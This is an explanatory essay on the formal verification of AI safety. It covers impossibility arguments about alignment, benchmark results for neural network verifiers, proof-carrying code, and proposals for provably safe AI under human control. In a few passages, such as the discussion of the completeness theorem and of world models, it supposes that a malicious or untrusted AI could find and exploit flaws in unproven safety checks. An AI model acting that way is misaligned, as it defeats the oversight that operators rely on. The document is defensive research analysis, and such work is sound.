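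Hasan encodes each interaction with an AI as a string x that contains the input, the output and a policy such as a minimum stopping distance. Let P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy, and let K(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x. Hasan's theorem is that for all sufficiently large n, a sound theory T proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". Whatever P is, a proof of such a statement would include a proof that K(x) > n, which Chaitin's theorem rules out.

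Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant instances above a given complexity. This conclusion drops the second part of the statement without justification. Suppose the policy is that a car must stay at least two metres from every object in its sensor record. A record of random noise may have very high complexity, but checking the distances is a finite computation. If the record complies, the computation confirms it and can be turned into a proof in T. T may be unable to prove that the record is complex, but certifying compliance does not require that proof.

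If an algorithm can decide compliance, every compliant instance, however complex, has a proof. If no algorithm can even list the compliant instances, every sound theory misses some of them, but this follows from undecidability alone. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. If the conclusion were correct, that remedy would fail for the instances it is meant to help, because they would have no proof in T to attach.

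Hasan credits Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment: A Sisyphean Endeavor?* (2025), another preprint, as a key inspiration. According to Hasan, it establishes information-theoretic limits on AI security and alignment and connects them to Gödel's theorem. Gödel's theorem shows that a theory can neither prove nor disprove some sentences, so deriving a limit on AI safety from it also requires a reason to think those sentences include a safety claim that somebody needs to prove.

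### A trilemma for alignment certificates

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, a preprint from March, claims that no procedure for certifying alignment can have all three of these properties:

- **Soundness.** It certifies only aligned systems.
- **Generality.** It certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers every possible input.
- **Tractability.** Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

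Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm, even with unlimited time, can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. For certain simple neural networks an algorithm does exist, but the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

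The claim is therefore correct under standard assumptions, but it depends mostly on the demand that the checker certify every aligned system. A checker that accepts only systems submitted with a valid proof of alignment is sound. It runs quickly relative to the length of the proof, and its certificates cover all inputs. The only aligned systems it rejects are those submitted without a valid proof. According to the preprint itself, accepting some such rejections makes certification possible again.

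Agarwal adds two further barriers, both weaker. One assumes that two systems can behave identically on every input and still differ in alignment because they have different internal goals. This contradicts the paper's own requirement that alignment depend only on the function a system computes. The evidence cited concerns systems that agree during training but differ later, so they do not behave identically on every input. For example, a game-playing agent learned to run to the end of a level, where the coin had always been, instead of learning to seek the coin.

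The other barrier is that a verifier with limited time can test a system on only finitely many inputs, and another system may behave the same on those inputs but differently on others. This limits testing, but under the paper's definition, the verifier receives the system itself, and a verifier that can read a program may prove something about inputs it never tries.

A May revision, retitled *No Certificate for Alignment*, replaces generality with completeness and keeps two barriers. One of its proofs still treats the verifier as if it could only query the system. *No Certificate for Alignment* also notes that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete, so Rice's theorem does not apply to them directly.

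The paper also reports an experiment with a network that has two inputs and 32 hidden units, whose output is required to be at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square of inputs. A fast, sound method that tracks upper and lower bounds through the network certified this property on regions covering up to 49% of the square, but could not certify the whole square. According to Agarwal, this confirms the trilemma on a real trained network. But the hidden units correspond to at most 32 lines, which cut the input plane into at most 529 pieces, and the output is linear on each piece. An exact check only has to evaluate the network at the corners of the pieces inside the square. The failure therefore reflects the method's rough bounds, not a limit on verification. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of points, so the property may not hold on the whole square.

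Agarwal's practical advice, which doesn't depend on these details, is that a safety claim should state which inputs it covers, what error rate it allows and which specification it uses. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly limits its claim. It argues that certifying alignment across open-ended deployment is generally infeasible, but adds that the computational limits do not make every restricted system hard to verify. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) includes a computational barrier to checking alignment among its "Five Pillars of Impossibility". Any such barrier needs the same scrutiny, because showing that a class of systems is hard to verify does not show how hard a particular member is to verify.

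### Self-modification and towers of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita also argues, in a June 2026 preprint, that no one can certify that a general AI will stay safe as it changes itself. The preprint models self-modification as a computable rule that turns every program into its next version. The argument assumes that the rule's effect depends only on what a program computes, that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never answers anything counts as unsafe both before and after the update.

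The main theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. This follows from Rice's theorem because, under these assumptions, whether the status changes depends only on what the program computes, and it changes for only some programs.

The paper concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that eventually stops changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general. A small example contradicts this. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every input with an action number other than 7, the action that floods the plant, and each update adds 2 to every answer. A program that always answers 5 is safe, but its next version always answers 7, so this update rule satisfies the theorem's assumptions. If the first program always answers 8 instead, its later versions answer 10, 12, 14 and so on. PA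 can prove by induction that every answer in this sequence of versions is even, so no version ever answers 7. The sequence is certifiably safe forever, although every version computes something new.

The preprint also states that, under the theorem's assumptions, no algorithm can take a program known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. The preprint's own example of a rule that satisfies the assumptions contradicts this. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update removes its answers to all inputs except 0. No updated program is safe, so an algorithm that always replies "unsafe" is correct.

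The paper also claims that the same undecidability applies to every supervisor in a chain where a second AI checks the first, a third checks the second, and so on. This assumes that each supervisor is Turing-complete and modifies itself in a way that can break its safety. But designers can choose a fixed supervisor, such as a proof checker for T, which always halts, never rewrites itself, and can check a proof about a system far more complex than itself. Löb's theorem and bugs in the checker still limit how far it can be trusted.

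A further theorem shows that a system can pass every check forever and still be unsafe if the verifier examines its behaviour on only finitely many inputs at each stage. For each stage, one can construct a system that behaves well on the inputs checked and badly on all others. This limits what testing can establish, but it does not apply to a verifier that reasons from the code. The paper also notes that a new version runs without a certificate if it starts work before its verification finishes. This is true of any system and can be avoided by waiting for the result.

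### Incompleteness, chaos and growing capabilities

In the December 2025 preprint *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly combines incompleteness with chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. An initial error ε with growth rate λ becomes at least about ε·e^(λt) after time t, up to a constant factor. A predictor that tolerates an error of δ is therefore reliable for at most about (1/λ)·log(δ/ε) units of time. Ganguly argues that a consistent reasoning system cannot compute how far ahead it can predict for arbitrary chaotic environments.

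The universal version is plausible, since an environment could contain an arbitrary program. But Ganguly only sketches a proof, appealing loosely to the halting problem and Gödel's second theorem. Ganguly notes that "the error always stays within bounds" is a Π₁ sentence, as is the statement of a system's own consistency, which a consistent system cannot prove. This doesn't show that the system cannot prove the sentence about the error. The formula also puts an upper limit on how far ahead the agent can predict, so when the constants are known, the search for the exact horizon is bounded, unlike a search for the step at which a program halts.

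The prediction horizon can be easy to find for particular systems. One example is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part. An initial error of 2⁻²⁰ doubles at each step and reaches 1/8 after 17 steps. An agent can prove this about its own predictions, and each extra binary digit of precision extends the horizon by one step. Ganguly does not claim a new incompleteness result but concludes that self-verification "inevitably" degrades over long horizons, which the sketch does not establish.

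Majumdar's March 2026 preprint, *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, is mainly about how much AI systems gain from growing. Suppose each system in a series solves every task its predecessor solved, and the mix of tasks stays fixed. The share of tasks solved never falls and can't exceed 100%, so the gains must eventually approach zero. The theorem is correct but sets no limit on how long this takes. A series that gained one percentage point at each of 99 steps would satisfy it.

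A later part of the paper applies the classical theorems to a system that reasons in a theory T. By Rosser's theorem, T leaves some sentence undecided, and Majumdar infers that the AI system as a whole cannot solve the task of deciding it. The inference fails because the paper defines the tasks solved by proof in T as only a subset of the tasks the system solves. A system whose formal reasoning is limited to PA might still correctly answer that the Goodstein program always halts, for example because its training data contained Goodstein's theorem.

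If we count only proofs in T, the conclusion is correct but repeats Rosser's theorem. A later system with more axioms may also settle the undecided sentence. The paper measures capability as the probability that the system can solve a randomly drawn task. The theorem does not show how much undecided sentences affect this probability, since they could make up any share of the tasks, including none.

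## Verifying trained neural networks

Today's trained neural networks are hard to verify, but not because of incompleteness. A trained network is a fixed list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. If inputs have a bounded size and the computer stores each number in 32 bits, there are finitely many possible inputs, and somebody could in principle run the network on all of them. The record of those runs would be a proof. Even Robinson arithmetic therefore proves or refutes every claim of the form "all inputs in this range lead to outputs in that range". Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this either, because it only rules out a general method that works for all programs.

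Testing a trained network on every possible input would take too long. A network with only five 32-bit inputs can receive 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of values, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. A computer that tried a trillion of them per second would need about 5 × 10²⁸ years. Verification tools therefore reason about whole ranges of inputs at once.

### Two hidden units by hand

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a parameter, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a tiny network with two ReLUs as their running example. With input x and output y, it can be written as

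h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ − h₂.

Suppose this network passes on requests to adjust a valve at the plant. The requested change x lies between −1 and 1, and y is the change made. The specification is that y never exceeds x by more than 0.1. In fact y always equals x, but a verifier has to establish this from the parameters.

Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, track the lowest and highest value of each quantity separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1. Since x is at least −1, y − x is at most 2. This bound is true but far too weak, because the method ignores how h₁ depends on x and so combines h₁ = 1, which requires x = 1, with x = −1.

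Linear bounds keep some of that dependence. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2, and h₂ is at least −x/2. So y − x is at most (x + 1)/2 + x/2 − x = 1/2, which is four times tighter than the previous bound but still not tight enough.

Splitting into two cases shows that y = x. If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x. If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so again y = x. In each case the ReLUs are linear, so the analysis loses no precision.

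The drawback is the number of cases. Each ReLU is either on or off, so two ReLUs have four combinations (two of which occur here only at x = 0), and n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ. The best current tools combine the methods in a procedure called branch and bound, which computes linear bounds for the whole range, splits the range only where the bounds are too loose, and repeats this on the pieces.

### Why some networks defeat every shortcut

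Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Translating a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network can show why. The puzzle is to satisfy every clause in a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c" by setting each variable to true or false.

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
2. Each clause becomes a ReLU. For "a or b or not c" it is ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
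3. Two more ReLUs per variable rule out values in between. The expression ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise.

The network adds up the clause terms in one output and the variable terms in another. Some input makes both outputs 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

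A claim that the property fails is also easier to check than a claim that it holds. Anyone can confirm a failure by running the network on one bad input, but the only known proof that the property holds may be a list of exponentially many cases.

A hard class of problems, like an undecidable one, may contain many easy members. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four of the competing tools solved every one.

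Katz and colleagues made the field well known by verifying properties of 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take in the speeds and courses of two aircraft and advise whether to turn. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases to check, or about 10⁹⁰. Earlier tools had handled only a single layer of 10 to 20 units. Their algorithm, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It lets some ReLUs temporarily have the wrong output, repairs them one at a time, and splits into cases only when repairs fail. Most ReLUs did not need splitting. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

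The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

### What the tools can do in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026 the track grew to 11 teams and 24 benchmarks. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the track's 3,373 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

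That percentage flatters the field, because nearly a third of the problems come from one benchmark with a very small network. The results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice in a range of flight situations | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Same class for all points in a 30-dimensional box | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
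| VGG-16 | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixel values | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most ReLUs fixed. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner failed on more than a third of their problems. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the benchmark's designers had removed the problems that a simple method could solve.

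Networks can be trained to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. In another benchmark, a network trained this way labels 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove within 1,000 seconds, for only 66% of the set, that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value makes the network mislabel the photograph.

Eight of the competition's 13 verification tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT answered "proved" for all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. This is hard to check because the designers had filtered out problems with known counterexamples, so a wrong "proved" would probably go unnoticed. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written in two months mostly by the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 and incurred no penalties. Most of these tools do not produce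 proofs that a small independent checker could examine, so users have to trust the whole program. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

The network that a tool analyses can also differ from the one that runs. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two programs that perform the same network's operations in a different order can therefore place an input close to the limit on different sides of it. The 2026 rules fix one reference program to decide such cases, which makes the results reproducible but does not extend a proof to other hardware.

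### Transformers and inputs of any length

Language models are transformers that take text of varying length, so the argument from finitely many inputs may not apply to them. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a sequence of symbols and accept or reject it. The question is whether an algorithm can determine, for any such transformer, whether it accepts at least one input. This covers verification, because one can build a transformer that accepts exactly the inputs that violate a property.

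They prove the question undecidable for an idealised class of transformers. The proof relies on several assumptions together:

- Inputs can have any length.
- The numbers that encode each symbol's position grow without limit.
- Attention, the mechanism that decides which symbols influence each other, puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions.
- Precision is unlimited, or at least grows with the logarithm of the input length.

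With these resources, a transformer can check whether its input describes a correct solution to a tiling puzzle of unlimited size, and no algorithm can decide whether such a puzzle has a solution.

Limiting the input length makes the question decidable. The problem is then NP-complete if its complexity is measured against the limit itself, but NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured against the number of digits needed to write the limit. (A limit of a billion symbols takes only 30 binary digits to write.) NEXPTIME provably contains problems far harder than any in NP. Fixing the number of bits used for each number also makes the question decidable, even for inputs of any length, but Sälzer and colleagues show that it can still be NEXPTIME-hard.

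Deployed language models use a fixed number of bits and have a maximum input length, so the undecidability result does not apply to them. The hardness results describe the worst case, but ordinary cases also have too many possible inputs to check one by one. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible inputs of just eight tokens.

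*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies related methods to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to check whether the model's predicted next token stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the input. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor, and random tests and deliberate attacks then check for wrong certificates. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of cases for changes within one radius, but the tests found errors. With a factor of 2, the tests found no errors, but the share certified fell to 40%. Choosing a safety factor this way is reasonable engineering, but it does not prove that the certificates are correct, and the property covers only one token at a time.

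### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

The methods described so far treat the parameters as arbitrary numbers. If researchers understand how a network computes its answer, they may be able to skip checking most of the cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using a very small transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained 151 such models with about 8,300 parameters each, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

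The goal was to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the model's parameters and a mathematical argument that, for any model of this kind, this number never exceeds the true accuracy. A mistaken theory of how the model works can therefore weaken the bound but cannot make it false.

Researchers examined the models' parameters and found that the models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Each increase of one, say from 40 to 41, multiplies the attention by about 3.4 on average. If the input is 41, 40, 40, 40, the 41 gets about 53% of the attention, slightly more than the three 40s combined.

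This explanation shortens the proof, which has to cover only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) instead of every sequence. If the model gets the relevant sequences of this kind right even in the worst order, it also gets the mixed sequences right. There are at most 64³ such combinations, about 262,000, and that limit stays the same for longer inputs. Checking every sequence of ten numbers instead of four would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

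| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Use the separate roles of the model's parts | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third reduces computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by a further 25 points. Some proofs of similar length guaranteed an accuracy of only about three in a million, which is too low to be useful.

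Gross and colleagues trace these losses to what they call compounding structureless errors. The explanation leaves small residues in the parameters that look like noise. If 100 such residues each shift a result by 1 in a random direction, the total shift is typically about 10. Without information about their directions, a proof must allow for a shift of 100. Interval bounds were loose in the valve network for the same reason, and each added layer can multiply the errors further. Some researchers respond by estimating the combined effect without proving it.

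*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to test explanations, since an accurate and simple explanation should yield a tight bound and a short proof. It cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. At present, the method seems more useful for testing explanations than for safety guarantees, because the 2024 demonstration covers a single layer on a task that a one-line program performs perfectly.

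### Properties that nobody can write down

Even if a tool could instantly settle any question about any network, the user would still have to write the question as a formula. In the competition, this usually means a range for each input and a set of inequalities for the outputs. "The other aircraft is close and on a collision course" is easy to write this way because distance, speed and heading are themselves inputs. Compact proofs have the same requirement. Gross and colleagues write that their approach covers any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification".

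Even image classifiers are hard to specify in this format, because no formula over pixel values picks out the pictures that contain a stop sign. The benchmarks instead start from a photograph that a person has labelled and require the network to give the same label to all nearly identical images. Meeting this requirement for one photograph does not guarantee correct labels for different photographs.

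Half of the safeNLP benchmark concerns people who ask a chatbot whether it is human, which is the closest the competition comes to the subject of deception. The designers took such questions and generated rephrasings, partly with a language model. A second model turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers then drew the smallest box around each group of rephrasings, and the property to be verified is that a small classifier labels every point in the box as a question of this type.

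A proof of this property does not guarantee that the chatbot will recognise every phrasing of the question or answer it honestly. A new phrasing may fall outside every box, and the model that turns sentences into numbers is not part of the verified network. Counterexamples are hard to interpret because they are points in a 30-dimensional space and may not correspond to any sentence. The winner found them for 662 of the 1,080 boxes across the whole benchmark, which also includes medical questions.

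"The model is not deceptive" is much harder to state formally. Whether an answer deceives depends on what is true, what the model in some sense takes to be true, and what the reader will come to believe. None of these appears in the input or output as a number that a formula could use. Interpretability research might one day find where the network represents what it takes to be true, and a specification could then require answers to match that representation. The representation would need a definition exact enough to hold on every input, including inputs where the network works differently from the cases researchers studied.

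The property "the model causes no harm" is also difficult to specify formally, because harm happens outside the network. The same paragraph about a chemical reaction may help a student or a poisoner. A formula for harm would have to describe how people use the model's output and what results, so some researchers want to include a model of the world in the specification.

One could instead train a second network to score answers for deception or harm, and verify the formal property that the score stays below some limit. One of the image benchmarks already uses a second network in this way. The first network generates pictures of a car at a requested distance, and the second estimates the distance shown. But the proof would establish only that the scores stay below the limit. If the second network wrongly gives a harmful answer a low score, the model can give that answer and still satisfy the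 specification.

Some useful properties of language models need no such judgement, for example that the output never contains a command to open the drain valve. But a short program can enforce this by checking each output and blocking the command, so nobody needs to verify the network.

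## Requiring proofs for the designs and outputs of advanced AI

A filter can block a command to open the drain valve because the command is easy to recognise. A long control program or a month's plan of valve settings is much harder to judge, and an untrusted AI's assurance that its plan is safe is weak evidence. But the plant's operators can require the AI to attach a proof to each program or plan, and run nothing until a small checker has accepted the proof. They can then use a neural network that nobody understands to produce the programs and plans.

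### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from operating systems. Users sometimes want to run their own code inside the kernel, where a faulty program can overwrite anything in memory. Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, and anyone who sends the kernel a program has to include a proof that the program obeys the policy.

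In their simplest example, the kernel keeps a table with two words of memory for each user, a tag followed by a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry. It may change the data word only if the tag is not 0, and it may not read or change the rest of the table. The kernel starts the program with the tag's address, a, in register r0. The data word is 8 bytes later, at a + 8.

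Suppose a user wants to add 1 to the data word whenever the policy allows it, and sends these seven instructions, written here in plain notation:

```
1  r1 = r0 + 8
2  r0 = word at address r0 + 8     (the data word)
3  r2 = word at address r1 - 8     (the tag)
4  r0 = r0 + 1
5  if r2 = 0, go to line 7
6  write r0 to address r1
7  return
```

The code is deliberately awkward, like the output of an optimising compiler. It reads the data word before checking the tag, and it reuses r0 for a different purpose. The kernel handles the request in three steps.

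1. It works backwards through the instructions and collects the conditions that their memory accesses require. The result is a single sentence, the safety predicate. It states that whenever the kernel starts the program as the policy describes, a + 8 is readable, a + 8 − 8 is readable, and if the word at a + 8 − 8 is not 0, then a + 8 is writable.
2. It checks that the attached proof proves exactly this sentence. The main step is that a + 8 − 8 = a, so the word in question is the tag. The policy supplies the rest.
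3. It runs the program at full speed, with no further checks.

The second step took 1.4 milliseconds on a workstation of the time, and the proof checker was about five pages of C. The user's software had found the proof automatically.

The kernel computes the safety predicate from the code it received, so the sender cannot substitute an easier claim. If somebody deletes line 5, for example, the predicate requires a + 8 to be writable whatever the tag is. This requirement doesn't follow from the policy, and the old proof no longer fits. A digital signature would not catch this change if the sender made it, because a signature identifies the sender but doesn't show that the program is safe.

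Necula and Lee's main experiment used packet filters, short programs that decide which incoming network packets an application receives. They wrote four filters of 8 to 47 instructions, and the kernel took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds to check each proof. The standard method at the time interpreted each filter and tested its memory accesses as it ran, which made it about ten times slower. One filter had to process 1,200 packets, a little over a second of traffic on their university's network, before its faster execution made up for the time spent checking its proof.

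The same approach works for circuits. In *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3* (2014), a customer orders a circuit configuration from a producer, who also supplies a property that holds when the circuit starts, remains true after every step, and implies that the circuit is safe. ("Every answer is even" was such a property for the self-modifying program that never answered 7.) The customer checks the property against the delivered circuit and their own safety requirement, so a proof about some other circuit is useless.

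### Why Löb's theorem does not block this

The kernel receives each proof before it runs the program, so it never needs the reflection principle that Löb's theorem prevents it from proving in general. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) explains that this approach lets the user of compiled code check the certificate without trusting the producer or verifying the compiler. The sender may reason in a stronger theory than the kernel's, as long as the finished proof follows the kernel's rules.

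The drawback of this arrangement is that the sender never gains general approval. Even if the kernel has accepted 10,000 good programs, that doesn't guarantee that the next one is good. An AI therefore has to submit every program and plan for checking, however good its record. The operators cannot leave the AI in charge of the plant, but they can hand over control to a particular program it wrote once they have checked that program's proof.

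Löb's theorem becomes relevant again if that program itself reasons. For example, if the AI submits the gatekeeper described earlier, it cannot attach a proof, because a consistent T cannot prove that the gatekeeper will refuse action 7. The arrangement therefore works best for programs whose safety follows from what they compute, such as the division program, and worst for successors meant to reason for themselves.

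### Guaranteed safe AI

The table-entry policy concerns only the computer's memory. A policy for a chemical plant has to mention temperatures, pipes and people, so the proof needs a description of them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general scheme for such cases. Their co-authors include Russell and Tegmark, two of the three researchers who had given the 2015 warning about Gödel's theorem. The scheme has three components:

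- a **world model**, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which provides a quantitative guarantee, with evidence that others can audit, that the AI or its output meets the specification in the world model.

For the plant, the world model might be a set of equations for how pressure responds to valve settings, with a range of possible values for each uncertain quantity. The specification might be that the pressure has at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of exceeding a certain limit. The verifier would check a proof that a proposed control program meets this specification for every combination of values in those ranges.

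Each component can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Weak version | Stronger version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
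| Specification | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Hand-written formulas for a few limited properties | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

People can benefit from a proof without reading it, because a few hundred lines of code are enough to check it. The strongest specification in the table is hardly a realistic target. The strongest world model is available only for properties like memory safety, where the policy covers everything that matters.

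The word "guaranteed" overstates what parts of this range provide. The definition also admits estimates that become correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, and logical inductors showed how little such convergence implies about an estimate's accuracy at any particular time. Dalrymple and colleagues do say that strong guarantees need at least a known bound on how much the verifier has left unchecked after a finite time. Their worked examples also vary in how precise the specifications are. The specification for translating a program from C to Rust is fairly clear, requiring that the two programs do the same thing and that the new one lack certain security holes. For an AI that designs interventions in the climate, the specification is to ensure that the climate is stable and the ecosystem healthy, but somebody would still have to formalise that goal.

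The scheme supplements the proof with a monitor that compares what happens with what the world model predicts, and hands control to a simpler backup system if they disagree. A self-driving car cannot safely switch off its controller on a motorway, for example, so its backup has to bring it to a safe stop. The backup needs its own guarantee, under weaker assumptions. Operators can also limit how long a system runs before it needs new approval, which makes the proof easier because it has to cover only that period.

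### The case that only proof is enough

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to advanced AI that people can be sure of controlling. They would extend proof-carrying code to the whole technical infrastructure. Graphics processors would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, and DNA synthesisers and drones would carry out only proven instructions. Tamper-resistant hardware would check the proofs under rules they call provable contracts, and further rules would govern how people may change those contracts. AI would write the programs and the proofs but not the proof checker, and people would keep control of the specifications.

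The proposal's example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The group would need a design program, processors to run it on, a synthesiser and drones, and each would require a proof of safety that the group could not supply. If one of these checks failed, the others might still stop the attack, which is a strength of the proposal.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks. A neural network would learn a task, and other AI tools would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as code that a prover can handle. They expect no loss of performance because they think neural networks are special in how they learn, not in how they run. This extraction and rewriting is the least supported part of the plan. Nobody has shown how to do it for a language model, and even for the tiny network that Gross and colleagues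 studied, the shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy far below its true accuracy.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that there is no alternative to requiring proofs. Their argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is distinct from his incompleteness theorems and states that a sentence can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every model of those axioms. They add that computers have only finitely many states, and infer that a safety property without a proof must have some way to fail. A powerful AI may find that failure, and a malicious one would exploit it.

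Every safety property of a completely described machine with finitely many states either has a proof or can fail, because a proof can check the states one by one. But a machine with 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ states, so the proof may be too long to carry out in practice. The safety of a plant also depends on more than its computers. Suppose the axioms omit that somebody has welded the drain valve shut. The operators then cannot prove that the valve stays closed, even though no AI can open it. The theorem shows only that the valve opens in some model of the axioms, and the real plant may not be that model.

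So a missing proof does not show that an attack exists. Treating unproven systems as unsafe may still be wise when a capable opponent is looking for weaknesses, and that is a better argument for the policy than the completeness theorem. The 2024 paper, which Tegmark and Omohundro also signed, makes a more modest case, recommending a portfolio of safety methods and accepting that other routes to quantitative guarantees may exist.

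### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe general AI is feasible. A proof about the real world would rest on current physics, so it might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. He also worried that a design simple enough to prove safe might need far too much computing power to run.

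Future revisions to physics are probably the smaller problem. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely accurate in the conditions that matter for today's AI, and that a specification can forbid the system from leaving those conditions. They also acknowledge that a perfect theory of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends on details of human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics. Someone has to measure those details, and the measurements will be incomplete.

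They propose to include this uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the plan is safe in the model for n steps. The plan is then safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is one minute and ε is one in a million, the guarantee for a year is only 59%. If ε is one in a billion, it is 99.95%. The proof is equally certain in both cases. The difference comes from ε, which no proof checker can confirm and which has to come from evidence about the plant.

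Human operators are harder to model than physical equipment such as pipes. A model can include every action an operator might take, and the plan must then be proved safe in every case. This avoids having to predict the operator's behavior, but it makes many useful plans impossible to prove safe. If the operator might press any button at any time, a plan passes only if no combination of buttons causes an accident.

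Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a seriously dangerous AI must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it seems, because such an AI needs only one plan that works. Its model only has to be accurate about that plan, while a verifier's model has to be accurate about everything the AI might try. The AI's model may also consist of parameters that no human can audit.

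Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least requires writing them down. That is correct, and explicit assumptions are preferable to hidden ones because regulators and outside experts can challenge them. But writing assumptions down does not make them accurate enough for a strong guarantee.

### Whether the specification is right

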